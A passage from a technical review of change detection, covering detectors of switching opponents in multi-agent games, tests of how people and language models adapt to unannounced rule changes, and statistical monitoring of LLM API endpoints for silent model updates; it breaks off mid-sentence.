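*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) presents BPR+, which uses the agent's own payoffs instead. For each known opponent strategy, BPR+ stores how much each of the agent's policies should earn. After every payoff, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each strategy. If recent payoffs are improbable under all of them, it learns the opponent's new strategy, assuming the opponent won't switch again in the meantime. In the repeated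 prisoner's dilemma, BPR+ quickly identified a known opponent that always defects and played the best response.

Because BPR+ relies on payoffs, it can easily mistake a changed payoff for a changed opponent. Suppose it has models of two opponents in matching pennies, one who shows heads 50% of the time and one who shows heads 30% of the time. Each model describes the agent's payoffs with bell curves, as in the 2016 experiments. If the agent is playing heads against the first opponent and the reward for a match drops from 1 to 0.6, its payoffs average 0.3, which fits the second opponent better. After 30 rounds, the evidence favours the second opponent by more than 50 to 1. The agent then switches to tails but earns 0.3 instead of the expected 0.7, so the evidence starts to shift back towards the first opponent.

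An opponent may also be trying to predict the agent. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built Bayes-ToMoP for this case in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*. It estimates the opponent's strategy from the results of whole episodes, as well as what the opponent expects the agent to do. It gives the second estimate more weight while its win rate holds steady or improves. If its win rate over a set number of episodes is below a threshold, it concludes that the opponent is using an unknown strategy.

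In a simulated soccer game, Bayes-ToMoP won 99.8% of episodes against an opponent that used Bayesian reasoning like BPR+'s. BPR+ won 49.8% against the same opponent, as one would expect from two equally sophisticated players. Against opponents that only switched among fixed strategies, Bayes-ToMoP took longer than BPR+ to identify the strategy and won slightly less often (98.2% versus 99.4%). A theorem guarantees that Bayes-ToMoP will eventually identify any strategy in its library, but it doesn't limit how long this can take.

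Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, monitor only the other player's moves. Their method, OPS-DeMo, keeps a running error for each policy in a fixed list. A move with probability $p$ under a policy adds $1-p$ to its error, and the method then subtracts

$$\alpha\sum_a p_a(1-p_a) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The sum is the average error if the player follows the policy, $(n-1)/n$ is the average error if the player picks among $n$ moves at random, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the detector is. As in CUSUM, the total never goes below zero. When the error of the assumed policy reaches a threshold, the agent switches to the policy with the smallest error and plays the response it has trained for that policy.

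In the test, two predators had to catch two prey, and one predator changed its target every 100 steps. With OPS-DeMo, the other predator averaged 90 points per episode, compared with 60 for an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but without a detector. Mridul and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

In matching pennies, OPS-DeMo would miss any change in the opponent's play if the assumed policy is 50% heads. Either move adds 0.5 to the error and the method subtracts 0.5, so the error stays at zero even if the opponent plays only tails. Mridul and colleagues list uniform policies as a problem for future work.

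The last column of this table shows what each method would do if only the payoffs changed and the other players kept playing as before.

| Method | What it watches | What it needs in advance | If only payoffs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftER | Wrong predictions of the next state | The features on which the opponent's strategy depends | No extra alarms |
| BPR+ | The agent's own payoffs | Which features describe the game's state; known strategies are optional | May infer a different opponent |
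| Bayes-ToMoP | Episode results and win rate | A library of opponent strategies | May infer a different opponent |
| OPS-DeMo | The other player's moves | A fixed list of possible policies | No extra alarms |

DiGiovanni (2021) treats an opponent who switches strategies as part of a piecewise stationary MDP and gives a regret bound similar to the one claimed for MASTER.

### A bet against equilibrium

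The detectors described so far test whether a player has left a known or learned strategy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead test whether any player could do better by acting differently. Players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can gain on average by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time.

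The test needs to see everyone's moves and to know what every combination of moves pays, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't need to know the equilibrium. For each player $i$ and each action $a'$ that the player could have taken, it computes

$$X = u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a', a_{-i}),$$

the payoff of the player's actual move minus the payoff of $a'$ against the same moves by the others. A negative $X$ means that the player would have done better with $a'$. In equilibrium, $X$ averages at least zero for every player and action, so

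$$E = 1 - \lambda X, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1,$$

is an e-value, a bet with no expected profit. The test multiplies these factors from round to round and raises an alarm if the wealth from any bet becomes large enough.

Suppose both players in matching pennies have been mixing evenly, but the opponent now shows heads only 30% of the time. The matcher would do better by always showing tails. The matcher already shows tails in half the rounds, and $X$ is 0 in those rounds. In 35% of rounds the matcher shows heads against tails and $X$ is −1, and in the remaining 15% both show heads and $X$ is 1. The average of $X$ is −0.2, so always showing tails would gain 0.2 points a round. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the bet multiplies its stake by 1.2 when $X$ is −1 and by 0.8 when $X$ is 1.

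There is one bet for each action of each player, so the threshold has to allow for the number of bets. With $|A_i|$ actions for player $i$ and a permitted false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, it is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i |A_i|}{\alpha}.$$

By Ville's inequality, in equilibrium each bet has at most a $1/b$ chance of ever reaching $b$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $\alpha$, however long the game lasts. Matching pennies has four actions, two for each player, so the threshold at a 5% error level is 4/0.05 = 80.

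The best $\lambda$ depends on how much a player could gain, which the monitor usually doesn't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore spread the stake evenly over all values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. If some player could gain at least $\eta$ per round by switching to an action, they prove that the expected number of rounds until that bet reaches the threshold is at most

$$\frac{12\left(\log b + \log\frac{4}{\eta} + \log\frac32\right)}{\eta^2}.$$

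The proof considers only the part of the stake with $\lambda$ between $\eta/4$ and $\eta/2$. This part is a fraction $\eta/4$ of the total, so it has to grow by an extra factor of $4/\eta$. Its log wealth grows by at least $\eta^2/12$ per round on average. The log(3/2) allows for the last bet overshooting the threshold.

For $b$ = 80 and $\eta$ = 0.2, the bound is 12 × (4.38 + 3.00 + 0.41)/0.04, or about 2,300 rounds. If the monitor knew $\eta$ and chose one $\lambda$ to suit it, a second theorem would lower the bound to about 1,030 rounds. Both bounds hold for every game with that gain, and matching pennies is much easier than the worst case. A rough calculation for the matching pennies example gives about 140 rounds with the evenly spread stake.

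### How the test performed

Gauthier and colleagues simulated a game with two players and two actions each. In 300 runs of 4,000 rounds of equilibrium play, a cautious bet with $\lambda$ = 0.05 gave false alarms in 1% of runs, against a limit of 20%. With $\lambda$ = 0.4 and a limit of 5%, the rate was 3%. When one player could gain 0.05 per round, a bet with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1 took about 911 rounds on average to detect this at the 5% level. The general bound for the evenly spread stake would be about 44,000 rounds.

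They also tried a less strict rule for games with many actions, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the bets it flags rather than the chance of any false alarm. If two bets have done well at the same time, each needs to reach only half the usual threshold. This rule never raises an alarm later than the strict one, and in the small game it was about 1.15 times as fast.

The gain was larger in a 20-player version of rock-paper-scissors. Fifteen players chose each move equally often, while five chose rock 60% of the time. On average, the strict rule raised an alarm after 2,025 rounds and the looser one after 1,248. Using the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most promising of the 60 bets reduced these averages to 1,438 and 802.

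Most of the alarms pointed to the players who were still choosing evenly. Because rock was played so often, an even player could gain about 0.05 points a round by switching to paper. The rock players could also gain from switching to paper, but slightly less, and there were fewer of them. An alarm therefore identifies a player with a reason to change, who may not be the one whose play changed. In matching pennies, too, the matcher holds the winning bet, though only the opponent's play has changed.

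### Games with states

Checking for equilibrium is much harder when moves affect later rounds, because the monitor would have to know how the whole game would have gone after a different move. For these stochastic games, Gauthier and colleagues test whether each player follows a given policy. In state $s$, a player's action $a$ multiplies the stake by

$$\frac{\pi^{(1)}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

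where $\pi$ is the expected policy and $\pi^{(1)}$ a suspected alternative. With one bet per player, the threshold is the number of players divided by $\alpha$. The expected delay is at most $(\log b + C)/D$, where $D$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the player visits and $C$ is the largest possible change in log wealth in one step.

They tested this on a small soccer game in which an attacker sometimes became timid, moving away from the goal or standing still. When the attacker mixed a fraction $\varepsilon$ of timid play into its equilibrium policy, the detection time grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as the theory predicts. Halving the amount of timid play therefore made detection take about four times as long.

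In a predator-prey game, the monitor tested the assumption that a predator wandered at random against the alternative that it sometimes chased the prey. The fraction of chasing was unknown, so the monitor averaged the likelihood ratios for five possible fractions. The delay again grew as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In one run with 60% chasing, the wealth passed the threshold of 20 after eight moves.

This test never uses payoffs, so a payoff change can trigger it only by changing what players do. It is the better choice for detecting a changed opponent if the old policy is known.

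### What an alarm from the equilibrium test means

An alarm is evidence that some player could gain by switching to another action, given the payoffs the monitor has recorded. It isn't evidence that anything has changed, because the players may never have been in equilibrium. The test can also miss a change. For example, it raises no alarm if all drivers move from the left side of the road to the right, because both arrangements are equilibria and no driver gains by deviating from either.

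The delay bound assumes that the deviation starts in the first round. Gauthier and colleagues compare their method to Abraham Wald's sequential test rather than to CUSUM, and Wald's test decides between two hypotheses about a whole stream. If the players in matching pennies mix evenly for 1,000 rounds before the opponent shifts to 30% heads, the bets lose money during those rounds and the delay grows from about 140 rounds to roughly 500. Starting a new bet every round, as in the e-detectors described earlier, should avoid this, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't test it.

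The theory also assumes that every round is an independent draw from the same joint strategy. Suppose the matcher mixes evenly, while the opponent shows heads for 100 rounds and then tails for 100. Over all 200 rounds, the opponent plays heads and tails at the equilibrium frequencies, but with $\lambda$ = 0.2 the bet on "always heads" reaches 80 after about 50 rounds. The alarm is useful because heads was the better move at the time, but the opponent may have followed this pattern all along.

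Human players often break the independence assumption. In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) tested whether 500 people, who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, chose the three moves equally often and whether their successive moves were independent. The combined test rejected this hypothesis for 195 players (39%). Of these, 178 failed the independence test and 27 failed the frequency test, including ten who failed both.

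### If the payoffs have changed

The equilibrium test takes its payoffs from a table, so its results can be wrong if the table is out of date. Suppose heads against heads now gives the matcher 0.6 points and the opponent 0.4, and all other payoffs stay the same. If both players fail to notice and keep mixing evenly, they are no longer in equilibrium, because the matcher could average 0.1 points more per round by always showing tails. But their moves have the same distribution as before, and so does every $X$ the monitor computes from the old table, so the chance of an alarm stays at or below 5%.

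If both players adapt, each shows heads 62.5% of the time in the new equilibrium. According to the old table, the opponent could gain 0.16 points a round by always showing tails, so the test will raise an alarm, after about 300 rounds by a rough calculation. A test that uses an out-of-date table therefore flags players who have adapted correctly, as well as missing those who haven't adapted.

Combining actual payoffs with the old table causes a different error. Suppose every match now pays the matcher 0.6, as in the opening example, and both players still mix evenly. This is still an equilibrium, since heads and tails remain equally good. If the monitor subtracts the points the matcher actually received from what the old table gives for the alternative, "always heads" and "always tails" both appear to gain 0.2 points a round. Gauthier and colleagues show that at most one of a player's two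 actions can be a profitable deviation in a game like this. If both bets keep growing, the payoff table is probably wrong.

A monitor that observes the actual payoffs can check its payoff table against them directly, as the Monopoly agents checked their rules. It can then correct any wrong entry and restart the equilibrium test. If payoffs are random, each pair of moves needs its own detector.

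## Behavioural tests: people and language models under unannounced rule changes

Most of the agents described so far came with a detector or a rulebook to check. People learning a new game and language models working on an unfamiliar task usually have neither. Psychologists have long tested whether people adapt to unannounced rule changes, and researchers now give similar tests to language models.

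These tests measure behaviour, so they show whether a player adapted, but not always why a player failed to. The player may not have collected the evidence, may have had it but not recognised the change, or may have recognised the change but not worked out the new rule.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The best-known test of this kind dates from the 1940s. The player matches each new card to one of four cards, which show, for example, one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A card with three red stars could go with the triangle by colour, the green stars by shape or the crosses by number. The player hears only "correct" or "incorrect". *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) used a version in which the rule changes without notice after ten correct answers in a row and the test ends after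 64 cards.

A perseverative error is a wrong answer that follows the previous rule. The first one after each change is unavoidable, because the player can't know about the change until the old rule fails. The feedback is never wrong, so one failure proves that the rule has changed. If the three rules give different answers for every card, a perfect player then has two rules left to try and picks the right one half the time. The player therefore makes an average of 1.5 errors per change, one of them perseverative.

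A low count of perseverative errors is therefore not always a good sign. Gemini 1.5 Pro made only 1.7 of these errors per test when it had to answer directly from pictures of the cards, but it almost never learned a rule that it could have kept using after a change. It made 6.8 when it reasoned in writing about text descriptions, because it completed nearly five rules and so faced nearly five changes.

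A fixed schedule also lets a player predict the change instead of detecting it. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the rule changes after five correct answers in a row. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of answers the player needed. A player who switches only after an error would average about 0.79 in the easy version, again assuming that no card matches in more than one way. The 11 people in the study averaged 0.82 on text descriptions, and 0.86 when they could see their earlier answers. Some of them may have learned to expect the change, or some cards may have matched in more than one way and hidden their mistakes.

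### When one surprise proves little

Card sorting doesn't test the harder problem of telling a change from noise. Matthew Nassar and colleagues studied that problem in a 2010 experiment where people repeatedly predicted the next number in a sequence. The numbers varied around an average that jumped without warning, so a large error could mean either a jump or an unusual draw.

How far people moved their predictions after seeing a new number depended on the size of their error and on how many similar numbers they had seen before. A simplified version of Bayesian run-length detection reproduced both patterns. People differed considerably, and the model accounted for this with a different hazard rate (the assumed chance of a change at each step) for each person. Participants adjusted predictions rather than raising alarms, so their results can't be compared directly with a detector's delay and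 false-alarm rate.

### Why studies of language models disagree

Three studies from 2025 tested language models on card sorting, with conflicting results. Hao and colleagues found that models could match or beat 30 healthy adults. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared five models with 120 people, and four of the models did better. But in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues found that six models did far worse than people had done in earlier studies.

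| Study | Models | Written reasoning | Models' result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.6 to 5.0 rules completed | About 4.7 |
| Hao and colleagues | The same three | No | 0.3 to 0.5 rules completed | About 4.7 |
| Li and colleagues | The same three, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Four better than people, DeepSeek-R1 level | 120 people tested |
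| de Langis and colleagues | Six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families | No | 27% to 44% of answers correct | 70% to 80% in older studies |

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the models reasoned in writing before answering. Hao and colleagues tested the same models on the same text descriptions with and without written reasoning, and GPT-4o completed 4.6 rules with it but only 0.3 without it. De Langis and colleagues used mostly weaker models, which may have lowered the scores further, but the stronger models also failed when they had to answer immediately.

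De Langis and colleagues deliberately left out written reasoning because people taking this test are told to answer quickly, so letting a model deliberate at length would make the comparison unfair. Li and colleagues gave their models much more help. They required a reason for every choice and showed the models their earlier reasons again in each round. They also told the models that the rule would change periodically and that an error message meant they should adjust. Their human participants got the same instructions. A warning alone is not enough, though, because de Langis and colleagues also told their models that the rule would change.

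The low scores in the study by de Langis and colleagues are weak evidence of whether the models notice rule changes. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give the right answer a third of the time, and the models scored close to that. Their accuracy didn't improve while a rule stayed in force. Between 31% and 50% of their answers followed the previous rule, but a model that hasn't learned the current rule will often match the previous one by chance.

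The models' success in the other studies also depended on details of the task. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would never combine two features. Without that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score hardly changed. GPT-4o completed 2.5 rules with pictures, compared with 4.6 with text, even when it reasoned in writing. Memorising the famous test doesn't seem to explain the high scores, because the models did about as well when the cards were replaced with alien planetary systems that differed in their orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons.

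Newer models show the same strengths and weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best matched or exceeded the human range on text. Scores were lower on images, where the weaker models often found the right rule and then drifted from it or went back to one that the feedback had already excluded. Automatic notes restating the current guess and the feedback tended to help in the hardest image version, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.052).

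Card sorting is a simple task, however, because the player knows the three or four possible rules, gets reliable feedback after every card and usually knows that changes will come. A model can do well on it and still miss a change when nobody has listed the possibilities.

### When a tool stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to office work. A language-model agent has to schedule meetings using three groups of five tools. All the tools do the same job, but only one group works at any time, and calls to the others return a bare failure message. The tools' names and descriptions don't show which group works, and nobody tells the agent when this changes.

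Each run lasted 90 turns. The first group worked for 15 turns and the second until turn 40. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways: the second group kept working, the first group started working again, or the third group worked for the first time. Each continuation split in three again after turn 65. Because the three continuations share a history, any difference between them must come from the change or from chance. Ye repeated the whole procedure 16 times for each of four models.

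The table shows the share of turns after turn 40 in which the agent completed its task. A turn counts if the agent called at least one working tool and the supporting tools it needed, even if it also called broken ones.

| Model | Second group keeps working | First group works again | Third group works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
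| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded largely by calling several groups at once. Only about half of its calls went to the working group, both when the second group kept working and when the first one returned. Like probing, calling several groups protects an agent against changes it hasn't noticed, but it uses more calls and takes longer. A high completion rate is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 recognised the change.

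MiMo-V2.5's return to the first group is even less informative. The model sent 82% of its calls there once that group worked again, but only 40% to the second group when that one kept working. It had probably never stopped using the first group, so an old habit looked like successful adaptation. The third group is a better test because the model had no earlier habit of choosing it.

Ye also added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. A failure here is as conclusive as a wrong answer in card sorting, so this simple rule is enough. The scores below show the effect on each model. Each score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.25.

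| Model | Usual prompt | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could evidently read the failure messages and act on them, but they often kept calling broken tools when the prompt didn't tell them how to respond. The other two models barely improved with that instruction. The instruction also hints that tools may stop working, so results obtained with it show how models respond to a failure more than whether they notice one unprompted.

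In two other sets of tasks, Ye also varied the description of the tools, presenting the groups either as rival providers or as parts of one service. In 53 of 64 matched comparisons, the agents called fewer groups when the groups were described as rivals. Calling fewer groups helped when the agents settled on the working one, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often settled on a broken one.

Some tests of changing environments don't hide the change. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game in which conditions shift every 25 steps, but the agent's log can include an entry that reads "ENV SHIFT". The four best models still won only 22% to 50% of games across the different board sizes. They also had to deal with noise, a limited view and spreading hazards, so their win rates don't measure how well they would notice an unannounced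 change.

### AdaExploreBench

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem, in which the agent must choose what evidence to collect. Its 256 episodes are set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent sees 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. Each case has eight numbers, and the agent picks one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule that uses only some of the numbers determines which action earns the highest reward.

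For instance, a security team might decide how firmly to respond to a suspicious login from the number of failed passwords, the amount of data sent out and the age of the account. The rule belongs to one of four families:

- An additive rule takes a weighted sum, so a strong signal on one number can make up for a weak one on another.
- A conjunctive rule follows the weakest signal, so every condition has to hold for a strong response.
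- A disjunctive rule follows the strongest signal, so one condition is enough.
- A lexicographic rule checks the numbers in a fixed order and stops at the first one that is clearly above or below its threshold.

For the last three families, each relevant number $x_j$ has a threshold $t_j$ and a direction $d_j$, which is 1 if high values call for a stronger response and −1 if they call for a milder one. With all numbers on a common scale, the signal is

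$$m_j = d_j(x_j - t_j).$$

Suppose the three signals are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.6. A conjunctive rule uses −0.3 and a disjunctive rule uses 0.6. A lexicographic rule that checks the signals in this order uses 0.1, unless 0.1 is too close to the threshold to count as clear. The same case can lead to different actions under different rule families.

The rule changes without notice after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, but the family stays the same. One relevant number stops mattering, another replaces it, and a third starts to have the opposite effect. In the security example, the time of day might replace the age of the account, and a large data transfer might now warrant a milder response because of a planned backup. Wang and colleagues chose changes that altered the best action in 25% to 75% of ordinary cases.

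Before each batch, the agent may probe by inventing up to 16 cases and seeing the payoff each of the four actions would give. It keeps these results, but from the batch itself it keeps only the payoffs, not the cases or its choices. The agent can therefore tell from falling payoffs that something has changed, but it needs probes to find out what.

An agent that tracked only whether its choices were right would need several batches to be sure the rule had changed. If its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the KL divergence would be 0.22 per case. For an average run length (ARL) of 1,000 cases, the usual formula gives a delay of about 31 cases, or four of the five to seven batches that remain.

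Repeating old probes is much faster. The payoffs contain no noise, so a different result for the same case proves that the rule has changed. If the agent's earlier probes resemble ordinary cases, repeating each one has at least a 25% chance of showing a new best action, and repeating ten would reveal the change at least 94% of the time.

### How eight models scored

Wang and colleagues report a calibrated accuracy that gives partial credit for nearly optimal choices, with random choices scoring 0% on average and perfect ones 100%. To measure recognition, they asked each model which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. They removed the questions and answers from the model's record each time so that these couldn't reveal the change. The recognition score compares the differences between the two answers with the actual changes, and penalises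 both missed and invented changes.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Recognition of what changed | Different probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67% | 64% | 88 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 48% | 99 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 45% | 113 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 26% | 42 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 10% | 23 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 21% | 10% | 13 | 0.1 |
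| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 14% | 8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 6% | 5 | 0.2 |

The eight models tested did not include the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the scores don't measure the best that current models can do.

Six models scored clearly above chance before the change, and they lost an average of 27 points in the first batch after it. They recovered only partly, and in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

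Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to say when they thought the rule had changed, so the recognition score can't be used to calculate detection delay or false-alarm rate, the measures used to evaluate change-point detectors. A model could also notice the change but score zero because it misidentified what was different.

### Collecting evidence, recognising the change and revising the rule

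Wang and colleagues ran three more versions of the test to find out what limited the models' performance. When the rule never changed, calibrated accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, but the weakest models gained less than one because they had learned too little for a rule change to lower their accuracy much. GPT-6 Sol also gained almost nothing, although it described fewer than half of the changes correctly, so its choices may have adapted better than its descriptions suggest.

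Giving the agents the full record of past cases, choices and payoffs helped more, raising accuracy by 9.4 points on average. Some of that gain probably came from learning the first rule better, so it doesn't measure how well they noticed the change. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the extra record. It probed much less, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on old evidence after the rule had changed.

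Making the agents probe before every batch raised the average number of different probes from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by two points. The 34 matches the average for the six lower-scoring models in the table, so this result seems to leave out Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Sol. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models chose uninformative probes, although they didn't measure probe quality directly.

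The weaker models often had no good evidence of the change because they rarely repeated an old probe, which would have shown whether the rules were still the same. Gemma-4-12B did so about once in every eight episodes, and GPT-6 Luna did so less than once per episode. They could still have noticed their payoffs falling.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a different problem. It repeated more old probes than any other model, yet Gemini-3.8-Flash recognised changes much better with fewer repeats. Some of DeepSeek's repeats may have missed the affected cases, but 16 should usually have been enough to expose a change. They probably often did expose one, and the model failed to recognise it.

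Within each of the five models that probed most, episodes with more repeated probes tended to have better recognition, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.66. The repeated probes may not have caused the better recognition, because an agent that already suspects a change has a reason to check its old results.

In 36% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could assess, the model gave an identical description of the rule before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 66%. In these episodes, the model either missed the change or recognised it without revising its description. The test can't distinguish between the two, but asking the model directly whether the rule had changed would help.

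Incomplete revisions are easier to identify. In 18% of episodes, the models correctly named the number that had stopped mattering and the one that had replaced it, but missed the reversal. The opposite happened in only 4%. A model that reports the replacement has detected a change, so its remaining error is in how it revised the rule. Models may score worse on reversals simply because they have to give the right direction both before and after the change.

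None of these tests gave a language model an explicit change-point detector. Ye's instruction to switch after a failure and the contradiction trigger in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* come closest, but both react to a single event instead of adding up weak evidence. In AdaExploreBench, a short program could repeat ten old probes before every batch and flag any changed results to the model. Comparing the same model with and without that program would show how much of its loss comes from failing to notice the change and how much from failing to learn the new rule.

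## Field data: changes in systems already in use

In the tests described so far, researchers usually made the changes themselves, but detectors also run on systems that change for other reasons. Software that calls a language model over the internet is in much the same position as a player whose game may change. It sends requests to an endpoint, an address where a provider serves a particular model. The provider may update the model, compress it to save money or move it to other hardware without telling anyone. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring such services as online change-point detection, applied to a score computed from each interaction.

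### Tracking a model's probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses these log probabilities to monitor services. The program sends a service the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities.

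Identical requests give slightly different numbers, partly because a provider processes each one together with other users' requests. The method therefore compares averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the mean log probabilities of token $i$ in two sets of replies, and $n$ tokens appear in either set, the statistic is

$$S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

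For example, if one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −2.0 to −1.6, $S$ is 0.3. If a token is missing from a reply, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that reply.

In the field study, the program queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It compared each block of 24 replies with the next and raised an alarm if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 values and also exceeded 1.0. A value of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule ignores small changes.

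The monitoring flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Endpoints joined and left at different times, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had no flagged changes. Two of the changes at free endpoints also appeared at the paid versions, so the number of separate events may be lower. In another case the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

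Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. If $S$ followed a normal distribution, a value 12 standard deviations above the mean would practically never occur by chance, but nobody has shown that it does.

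The researchers also tested the statistic on changes they had made themselves. For their TinyChange benchmark, they made 58 altered versions of each model, for example by training it on a few more conversations or deleting some of its weights. With five models, the method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every altered version looks more different from the original than every unaltered copy does. A method based on algebra questions scored 0.878, which is not clearly worse given the uncertainty, but using it for hourly monitoring would cost \$332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the researchers' method.

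The benchmark shows that log probabilities can reveal very small changes, often a single step of extra training. It doesn't test the field study's alarm rule, which has a minimum of 1.0 that would exclude many such changes. The method works only where providers return log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints did so on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. A provider that recognised the letter "x" as a probe could also keep giving the old answer to it, just as an opponent could exploit a fixed probing schedule.

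### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is cheaper than analysing long replies and needs only the first token of each answer. The researchers look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, to zero or as low as the service allows.

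Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.001, raising one score by 0.01 makes that token about 22,000 times as probable as the other, so a tiny change in the model turns a mixture of answers into a single answer. If a prompt has one clear favourite, the same change would usually leave the answer as it was.

The method, called B3IT, finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts. Each later check collects three answers per prompt and measures their total variation distance from the reference, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for answers with no overlap. The test statistic is the average distance over the five prompts.

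On TinyChange, with nine models, B3IT scored 0.9 with hourly checks costing \$2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only text scored 0.61 at that cost and needed \$67 a year to reach 0.88. However, a search for usable border inputs found at least one for 78% of the 131 endpoints surveyed.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. An evenly tied prompt gives an average distance of about 0.25 by chance alone. If its output settles on one of the two old answers, the distance is 0.5, the threshold itself. The rule may therefore have missed some of the small changes that border inputs are meant to reveal.

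It found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Two others may have been related to another notice from Together AI, but they occurred at different providers. Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that services became less stable.

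A fault that affects only some requests is harder to catch. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, so a monitor that sent that model 15 requests a day would have received only two or three affected answers a day.

### Accumulating evidence about an endpoint

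Other monitors compare the text of the answers. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stability Monitor, which converts short answers into lists of numbers called embeddings. It sends 800 requests, spread over a fixed set of prompts, to make one "fingerprint" of an endpoint.

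For each prompt, the monitor compares old answers $X$ with new answers $Y$ by their energy distance:

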